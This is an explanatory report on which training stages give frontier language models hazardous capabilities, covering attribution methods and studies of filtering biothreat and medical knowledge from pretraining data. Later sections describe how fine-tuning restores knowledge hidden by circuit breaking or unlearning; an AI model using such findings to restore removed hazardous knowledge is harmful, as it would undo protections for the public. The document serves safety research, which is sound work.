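# Which training stage gives frontier AI models their dangerous capabilities, and what counts as one training run

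## What stages does a frontier model pass through?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Nearly all are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights in stages, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes this process as a sequence of pairs (D, J), where D is the data for a stage and J is its objective, the quantity that training minimizes.

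Some of the abilities models gain from this process could help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Tracing such an ability to a stage requires knowing what the stages are, and developers disagree about their names, order and size.

### Pretraining

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The data is a very large, broad corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers, source code and text in many languages. The objective is next-token prediction. On a text of T tokens, a model with weights θ gets the loss

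J(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is its average surprise at each token, given everything before it. A token that the model rated at one in two adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it rated at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training nudges the weights, batch by batch, towards smaller losses. Nobody asks for any particular ability at this point. Whatever the model picks up about grammar, chemistry or Python, it picks up because that helps to predict the next token.

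The pretraining corpus now includes synthetic text as well as text from the web. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released the six fully open models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, including worked solutions in mathematics and code.

### Mid-training and long-context extension

Mid-training mostly keeps the pre-training objective but switches to better-chosen data: code, mathematics, question-and-answer pairs, example instructions and, lately, agent traces, which are records of a model using tools step by step to do a task. Developers usually keep some general text in the data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

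The term "mid-training" has no settled meaning. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it meant adding multilingual and long documents for phi-3.5, a period of controlled shifts in the data for Yi-Lightning, and a phase with a falling learning rate (how much each update changes the weights) for OLMo 2. "Annealing" is a name for that falling rate. The same stage is often called "continued pretraining", although Tu and colleagues reserve that term for further training on specialised data without trying to preserve the general mix. Liu and colleagues define mid-training loosely as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

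Long-context extension trains a model to use much longer inputs. Pretraining commonly runs on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. During extension, developers continue next-token prediction on sequences that they lengthen in steps, and they adjust how the network encodes position so that it can still tell distant tokens apart. In *K2-Horizon*, the limit rises from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

A long-context stage consists mostly of shorter documents. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, describes a 256K-token stage in which 128 billion of about 181 billion tokens came in sequences of up to 16K, and only 31 billion in sequences above 64K. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another open model family, reports using 50 to 63 billion tokens for each step of its extension, most of them drawn from the mixture of the preceding "cooldown" phase. A long-context stage therefore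 also trains the model on more ordinary curated data, which makes it hard to attribute any gains from the stage to length alone.

### Post-training

A base model, the model before post-training, continues the text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers or agent sessions. The loss is again next-token prediction, usually computed only on the model's side of the exchange. Many developers add preference tuning, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the better one.

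Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, because the model trains on its own attempts. The K2 Team's method is typical. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, a checker gives attempt i a reward r_i, and the attempt's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If 8 of 32 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group carries no signal and the team discards it. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves when the reward only marks attempts right or wrong.

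The inputs are tiny compared with those of pretraining. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained a "knowledge work" expert on 5,600 tasks and a reasoning expert on 7,500. But the model has to generate many long attempts at each task, so the number of tasks or training tokens is a poor measure of the computing effort.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model. It can happen at any stage where developers use text from another model. For instance, the K2 Team's fine-tuning data came mainly from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which other developers built.

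### A published pipeline, with its sizes

The companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish figures for each training stage. Fully open releases include them, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the best documented of these releases. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

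Training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 began with 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code problems, general-knowledge questions, instructions and "thinking traces", the written-out reasoning that some models produce before an answer. The team ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the results. They then extended the context from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000 by training on another 100 billion tokens of long documents mixed with mid-training data. The "Think" version then went through SFT, preference tuning and RL. The table compares these stages with those of the largest model in the newer release.

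| Stage | Olmo 3 32B, from Ettinger and colleagues | 375B model, from *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | 1.1 trillion tokens at 32K context |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 0.8 trillion tokens at 128K and 512K, as part of mid-training |
| SFT | about 2 days | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days |
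| Preference tuning | several days | none |
| RL | about 5 days, later 21 more | 4.7 days |

Pretraining accounts for about 96 percent of the tokens used to train the Olmo 3 base model. Mid-training and context extension together use less than a twentieth as many tokens as pretraining in Olmo 3, but about an eighth as many in the K2 model. The relative size of these middle stages thus differs by a factor of more than three between two open pipelines less than a year apart. These figures don't show the proportions in a closed frontier model.

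Post-training barely registers in a token count, but it accounts for a larger share of training time and hardware use. Everything up to the Olmo base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. After the release, the team continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs (the chips that do the training) and published the result as Olmo 3.1. That extra run used about 4,700 GPU-days (days multiplied by GPUs), about three times the 1,500 used for mid-training, while pretraining used some 40,700.

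Researchers and regulators more often count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. The rule works well for stages that train the model to predict tokens in existing text, but for RL it leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts.

### The order is not fixed

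Developers extend a model's context window at different points in training. They did so after mid-training for Olmo 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but before it for Llama 3.1, as Ettinger and colleagues note in their comparison of open models. The K2 Team extends context during mid-training and adds agent traces to the data as soon as the extension begins. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final pretraining stage of 0.9 trillion tokens that both extends the context to a million tokens and adds reasoning and agent data.

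Even when the stages are separate, a model can gain an ability in one stage that another is meant to develop. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training run of 100 billion tokens at 256K context, before the long-context stage. After mid-training alone, the model scored within about five points of the version that had gone through the usual long-context stage on RULER, a test of long-input use, at lengths up to 128K. At 256K, it trailed by 14 points.

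Post-training varies even more. Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, then preference tuning, then RL. The 375B K2 model had RL before SFT. The K2 Team trained five RL experts in parallel from the final mid-training checkpoint, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged their weights into one model in a few minutes, looked for what that model still did badly, and ran SFT to fill the gaps. Two mid-sized models in the same family had no RL. The smallest, at 0.9 billion parameters, alternated between mathematics and coding RL because its training degraded when the team applied the mathematics recipe to a later checkpoint. The team treats post-training as a cycle that restarts with feedback on each release.

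Any claim that an ability "appeared in RL" is hard to interpret because RL may come before or after SFT, and the SFT data may itself come from a model that has already been through RL.

### Hazardous capabilities

A hazardous capability is an ability that could materially help cause severe harm, whether the model would use it or refuse. Knowledge, skill and willingness are useful to consider separately.

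Knowledge is what the model can state or recognise, such as which traits make a pathogen spread easily or how a class of software flaw works. Skill is the ability to complete a task, such as working out why an experiment keeps failing, or finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program and writing code that exploits it. Willingness is whether the model does the task, either when asked or unprompted. A model can have extensive knowledge of network attacks but lose track of the task after four commands, and a model with both knowledge and skill can still decline every request.

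The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Much laboratory know-how is rarely written down, and it could go under either heading. A single test score also mixes all three. A model that refuses to answer scores badly on a test of knowledge, and a base model may too, because it hasn't learned to answer questions in the expected format. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. The two are hard to tell apart when evaluators use more training to elicit the ability.

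Four domains matter most here, and they draw on knowledge and skill in different proportions.

- Biology and chemistry relevant to weapons, where the worry is expert knowledge together with help in the laboratory.
- Autonomous action, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps with tools and little supervision. This is nearly all skill.
- Cyber offence, which needs facts about systems and flaws as well as persistence in using them.
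- Persuasion, which is an awkward case, because it has no obvious body of secret facts and overlaps with ordinary good writing.

### Why the origin matters

If an ability comes from documents in the pretraining corpus, a developer can try data filtering, which means removing documents or tokens on the subject before training begins. The developer has to decide this early, because reversing the decision could mean repeating pretraining, the longest stage. If the ability comes from RL on tool-using tasks, there may be no document to remove, and the developer has to look at the tasks and rewards instead. Filtering also removes chemistry that is useful in medicine, so it matters whether it would remove the dangerous ability at all.

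When to test for a dangerous capability also depends on which stage produces it. An evaluation at the end of pretraining would miss anything that later stages add, and a later stage can come after the public release, as it did with Olmo 3.1. If developers evaluate only the finished product, an earlier checkpoint may already have had a dangerous ability that staff could access and a thief could have stolen before anyone measured it.

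A rule based on total training compute mainly tracks pretraining wherever pretraining uses most of the compute. Total compute is a sensible proxy for hazardous abilities if they grow with pretraining, but a poor one if a short late stage can add them. The total also depends on where the count starts. Solar Open 2 began with weights from its predecessor, Solar Open 1, and the 375B K2 model learned in part from sessions that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated. A model's training lineage includes all the runs and teachers that contributed to its weights, and counting only the developer's latest run omits most of this lineage.

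## How can anyone tell which stage a capability came from?

Suppose a model fails every test of exploit writing after pretraining and passes some of them after RL. The scores show when the skill became measurable, but not whether RL introduced it. The base model may already have had the skill and failed only because of the test's format.

A claim about origin is really a claim about a model that nobody trained. Stage X introduced a capability if the finished model would lack it had the developer run X without the relevant data or reward and kept everything else the same. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, formalise a close relative of this definition. Let γ(x, θ) measure how well a model with weights θ does on task x, for instance the log-probability of the right answer. The effect of stage S is then

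τ_S = γ(x, θ_final) − γ(x, θ_without S),

where θ_without S are the weights that the same pipeline produces when it skips the updates of S.

Testing pretraining by skipping it entirely would credit it with nearly every capability, because a language model without pretraining can do very little. Removing only the relevant data gives a more useful answer, though someone has to decide which data are relevant. If a capability needs two stages, both meet the definition, and dividing the credit between them is a separate problem.

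| Method | What researchers compare or compute | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with data removed | Two models, one trained without the suspect data | The corpus and the compute for another run |
| Checkpoint comparison | Scores before and after a stage | Saved checkpoints |
| Identical later training | Different starting models after the same later stages | The starting models and the later data |
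| Relearning cost | The training needed to reach a given score | Weights they can train further |
| Document tracing | Training documents linked to an output | The corpus and, for some methods, the weights |
| Synthetic pipeline | Small models with every stage under control | An artificial task and a modest budget |

### Removing the data and retraining

The most direct test is to retrain a model with something left out and compare the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Both models in a pair started from the same random weights, but one was trained without the sentences that had a chosen property. This worked well for some points of grammar. For example, English allows "anymore" in "I'm not playing anymore" but usually not in "I'm playing anymore". The model trained with the relevant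 sentences preferred the correct sentence in 86 percent of such sentence pairs, while the model trained without them did so in 54 percent, close to chance.

Facts were much harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia correctly recalled about 660 of 3,221 facts that were reasonably supported by the text. The team then removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. Matching by name misses some variants, and a model can also infer a fact from related text or guess a common answer. So if an ability survives deletion, the filter may have missed some of its sources, or the ability may not depend on that kind of data.

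The other obstacle is the amount of compute that retraining takes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining checks. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B again would take roughly 170 times as many. One repeat may not be enough, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. The filtering experiments on hazardous science use retraining, but on models small enough to make it practical.

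### Comparing checkpoints

Testing a model before and after a stage takes far fewer resources. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a careful version of this test using SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software for a model to fix. The researchers ran each checkpoint eight times on 500 tasks and paired the runs with those of neighbouring checkpoints. They separately scored the format of the model's commands, its work on the code (opening the right files, editing them, running tests) and the final result.

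One stage introduced both agent traces and a context of 32,000 tokens. Formatting scores stayed high while the share of bugs fixed rose to 27 percent, so better formatting can't be the main explanation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the traces from that of the context length, or rule out that later training would have supplied the same skill.

### Giving different models the same later training

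Researchers can deal with that last problem by putting several starting models through identical later stages. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an NVIDIA team applied the same SFT on 100 billion tokens to a base model and two mid-trained versions of it, one with agent traces in its mid-training data and one without. On a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the base model scored 59.7 percent, the version without traces 60.5 and the version with traces 63.5. Most of the gain therefore depended on the traces, and a long SFT stage did not make up for their absence. The 0.8-point gain without traces may be noise, since the team's two baseline runs differed by one point.

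The team also tried scoring base models directly on quicker tests, such as predicting held-out code. Those scores did not reliably predict how the models ranked after SFT, which is a good reason to be wary of conclusions from base-model scores alone.

A result from this method can depend on the later training that the researchers chose. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on values rather than skills, differently mid-trained models behaved very differently after SFT but converged on roughly the same behaviour after RL without written-out reasoning. Skills may be more durable than values, but a later stage could also mask an earlier stage's effect on them. The effect of later training can also depend on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied to checkpoints from partway through pretraining reliably expanded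 what the model could do only if pretraining had left enough ability to build on.

### The cost of relearning

If a model gains an ability after only a little training, earlier training probably supplied most of what the ability requires. The NVIDIA paper cites the coding model Kimi-Dev. Its mid-trained version needed far fewer SFT tokens than the raw base model to reach the same agent performance.

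An older example shows how this measure can disagree with the counterfactual one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained models of the GPT-3 type on 100 billion tokens of Python code to make Codex. GPT-3 solved none of their 164 programming problems, and the largest Codex solved 28.8 percent at the first attempt. Models that started from GPT-3's weights learned faster but ended up no better than models that had skipped GPT-3's pretraining, so the skill did not depend on that pretraining. The team suspected that its code dataset was large enough to make up for the difference.

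How much training a model needs to relearn a skill is still worth measuring, because it gives a rough idea of how easily someone with a copy of the weights could add a dangerous skill.

### Tracing outputs to training documents

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a developer removed one training document, without any retraining. For a document z and an output z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

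Here L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which document z pushes the weights. The Hessian matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse converts the push into an estimated shift of the weights, and multiplying by ∇L(z′) turns that shift into a change in the loss on the output. A high positive score means the output would become less likely without z.

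The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop well before one. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute its inverse for a large model. The simplest approximation, GradSim, ignores curvature and compares the two gradients. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC breaks H into small factors for each layer.

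Sindlinger and colleagues checked all three methods against their retrained models, for which they knew which sentences had the property. Up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences had it for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35 percent did for facts. With K-FAC, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, so the choice of method affects the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a preferred claim.

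*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there. The same documents tended to influence many questions of one type, and they often showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code. If hazardous skills work like this, there may be no short list of documents that produced them.

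Text search is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The index covers every stage, and in one case a line of arithmetic from a competition answer matched a post-training document. Its developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Pretraining text makes up 99 percent of the index, and a mid-training source that also appears in pretraining is listed only under pretraining. Small changes to the text can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a program was enough to push its source down the ranking. An exploit for a new target would probably match very little of the training data.

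Document tracing also works poorly for RL, where the training text consists of the model's own attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of a whole stage from a detailed log of the training run. They fine-tuned a language model in three stages to detect toxic comments, then compared their estimates with the results of skipping each stage. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for this model and from 0.55 to 0.84 for a model of face images. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage, so the guarantee is weakest for pretraining. They have not shown that the method works on large models.

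### Building a small pipeline from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoid the problem of unknown data by generating all of it. They train models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems, with no overlap between the data for different stages. Because they set the number of operations in each problem, they know exactly what a model has seen, and they can change one stage while holding the others fixed. This shows clearly what each stage causes in very small models trained on synthetic problems, but the experiment can't establish whether the results apply to frontier models.

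### When does a model "have" an ability?

All these comparisons depend on deciding whether a model has an ability, and one attempt per task is not reliable evidence because outputs vary between attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

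Nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts and count c successes. Simply using c/n for p gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by imagining a random draw of k attempts from the n on record. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

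Any k recorded attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of draws with only failures is also (1 − p)^k. The estimator is therefore unbiased.

With one success in 64 attempts, the pass@k formula reduces to k/64, which gives a pass@1 of 1.6 percent and a pass@32 of 50 percent. The pass@32 estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. A 95 percent confidence interval for p, the chance of success on each attempt, runs from about 0.04 to 8.4 percent, so the true pass@32 could be anywhere from about 1 to 94 percent.

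With no success in 64 attempts, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true success rate p may be higher. The chance of 64 straight failures is (1 − p)^64, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 4.6 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the model might still solve the task as often as once in 22 attempts. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 straight failures. It is therefore hard to establish that a base model can't do a task, and an attacker who can check results automatically might well make thousands of attempts.

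*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as within a model's ability if the model solves it at least once in 64 attempts. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the RL-trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model had solved. On 100 mathematics problems, which the RL had not covered, it gained three and lost three, so some of the five gains could easily be chance too. The paper's formal definition allows unlimited attempts, but a model that gives every token some probability would eventually produce any answer, so a claim about what a model can do needs a stated number of attempts.

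Very large values of k also reward guessing. Random answers to a four-option question would include a correct one within 32 attempts more than 99.9 percent of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 for this reason. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one Codex model, the best setting was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More attempts don't fix a badly chosen test, either. They reduce the uncertainty about the tasks in the test but not about other tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out.

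### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can apply very few of these methods to a closed frontier model. Retraining and document tracing require the corpus, which is usually proprietary. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because several of the researchers worked there. Checkpoint comparisons require weights from before and after a stage, but customers can access only the finished model. Customers can estimate its pass@k, though refusals will lower the result. Comparing the model with the previous release doesn't isolate the effect of one stage, because the developer may have changed all of them.

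Open-weight models are easier to study. If a developer also releases the base model, anyone can test both versions and train them further. But the base model may already have gone through mid-training, and the NVIDIA team complains that technical reports rarely explain how developers built their mid-training data. An outsider who finds an ability in such a model can't tell whether it came from the broad corpus or from a late batch of agent traces.

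Developers could answer this question much better by using their own checkpoints and data. Short, identical SFT runs from several checkpoints would take a small fraction of the compute used in the original training. But few developers would repeat a frontier pretraining run just to see which capabilities the new model lacks, so direct evidence about the role of pretraining will mostly have to come from smaller models.

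## Does hazardous scientific knowledge come from the pretraining corpus?

In small models, most hazardous scientific knowledge seems to come from the pretraining corpus. Researchers have deleted documents about medicine or dangerous biology from a corpus and trained new models on the rest. Those models knew far less about the deleted subject and roughly as much about everything else. It is harder to establish how much of the knowledge mid-training supplies. Later training can restore the deleted knowledge for surprisingly little money if the right data is available.

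### Training a model without the dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then mid-trained it on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the mid-training data was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and example instructions.

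The team wanted to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless on their own but close to what someone developing a biological weapon would need. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology, genetic methods and the history of biological weapons.

Their filter had two steps. The first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and cell lines, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. About 91 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. In the second step, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge, and the team removed those it rated above about 1 percent. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

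The keyword search caught 98 percent of the labelled test documents that contained the target knowledge. But about half of the documents it flagged were about something else, so the classifier was useful.

The training data for the "strong filter" model excluded every document that the search flagged, without review by the classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of mid-training documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data, but the classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents and removed only 4.96 percent of all mid-training documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

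Many WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from their answer options, so the team adjusted the test in two ways. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three other language models answered about half the questions correctly when shown only the options. The team removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, leaving 868. They also ran a version that showed the model only the question, and took as its answer the option text it rated the most probable reply.

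The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Keywords" means the team discarded every flagged document, and "both steps" means the classifier reviewed the flagged documents first. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
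| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Both steps | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both steps | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, so nearly everything the unfiltered model could recall on this test depended on documents the filter removed. With the options shown, the filtered models kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that may come from general biology knowledge that helps rule out wrong options, and some from shortcuts that remained after the clean-up or documents the filter missed.

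The filter may have removed exam practice along with the biology. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice exercises, excluding any with blocked terms. Both models improved by about two points, so the ten-point gap between them remained.

### Pretraining or mid-training?

Comparing these models can't show which stage supplied the knowledge. They cover every pairing of the two filter strengths, but all the filtered models were filtered in both stages, so none combined filtered pretraining with unfiltered mid-training, or the reverse. Switching the filter strength in one stage changed the biology scores by at most 2.3 points, and the direction wasn't consistent across the two tests. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

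Mid-training may well have contributed more than its size suggests. It accounted for 9 percent of the tokens but about 8 million of the 43 million documents that the strong filter discarded. The team had put more science into this stage than the recipe they were following called for, so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio.

The missing experiment is to train a filtered checkpoint on the unfiltered mid-training data. The team released checkpoints from the end of pretraining, both with and without the filter, so someone else could run it. It would take only about 1,400 GPU-hours, judging by the 15,600 that a whole run took.

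*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the best current evidence on timing. It used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to 521 million parameters, and varied when filtering began. Letting medical text through for the first 40 percent of training made the filter about ten times less effective, on a measure explained below. Clean data later in training did not make up for the early exposure, so a developer who filtered only the mid-training data would probably leave most of the knowledge in place. The experiment doesn't test whether mid-training could supply the knowledge to a model whose pretraining had been clean.

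### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's main finding is that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Medical facts often appear in documents about other subjects. A news story about a war, for example, may include a sentence on how sand flies spread disease. Only about 23 percent of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens, and only half of the tokens in the documents that their document-level classifier flagged were medical. A document filter therefore has to discard a lot of harmless text or let a lot of medical text through.

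One study trained a classifier to label each token as medical or non-medical, then used the labels in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Filtering tokens harmed the model's biology ability less than filtering whole documents did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

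They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C_f ends up with loss L on medical articles. Unfiltered models reach lower losses as compute grows, roughly following

L_b = a · C_b^(−α),

where a and α come from the unfiltered models' results. Setting L_b equal to L and solving for C_b gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The slowdown is C_f / C_b. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. In other words, the model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

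The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller change in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. If α were 0.05, for example, the loss would be only about 1.6 times as high. The 7,000 figure is also an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the fitted line has to extend well below the smallest model's compute.

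Filtering still had a large effect on behaviour. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. They also gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

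### Anthropic's filtering and knowledge localisation

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

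That percentage is relative to the model's lead over guessing. An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives scores of 33.7 percent before filtering and 30.8 percent after. If guessing scores 25 percent, the lead shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model barely knew the material, so this result adds only modest support to the finding in *Deep Ignorance*.

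Knowledge localisation is an alternative to deleting the data. The developer trains on everything but confines what the model learns from dangerous text to a small, separate set of weights, for example by blocking the updates that this text would make to the other weights. The developer then deletes the separate weights before release. One training run can therefore produce two models, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. In principle, the method also copes better with labelling mistakes than filtering does. Another option is to distil a new model from one whose dangerous knowledge has already been suppressed.

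Localisation, like filtering, appears to have a greater effect in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roland and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of localisation on the target subject grew with model size, in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Anthropic has proposed a method called GRAM for controlling access to dual-use abilities, but hasn't tested it at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model. Its experiments measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Anthropic also says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, a problem that applies equally to filtering.

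### How cheaply can later training put the knowledge back?

If a filtered model lacks the knowledge, restoring it should take more training than reviving knowledge that a developer has suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 scientific papers about the target subjects. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and covered 305 million tokens.

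Models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, though that text taught the model nothing about hazardous biology. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is good evidence that circuit breaking hid knowledge that was still in the weights, and that the filtered models had never learned it.

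Rathi and Radford also measured how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Document filtering took about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. So a 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much training.

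#### Protein and genome models

Maiwald and colleagues directly measured how much effort recovery takes in protein language models, for which the missing data is easy to get. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how proteins fold or what a mutation will do, but a malicious user might want help designing a pathogen.

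The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Some trained on the full dataset and others on versions without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all known viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the entries.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the team scored the rankings by their correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. At 3 billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins but not their relatives lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed results for other proteins. As with Rathi and Radford's models, the filter's effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, viral predictions improved only 36 percent as much with the filter as without it.

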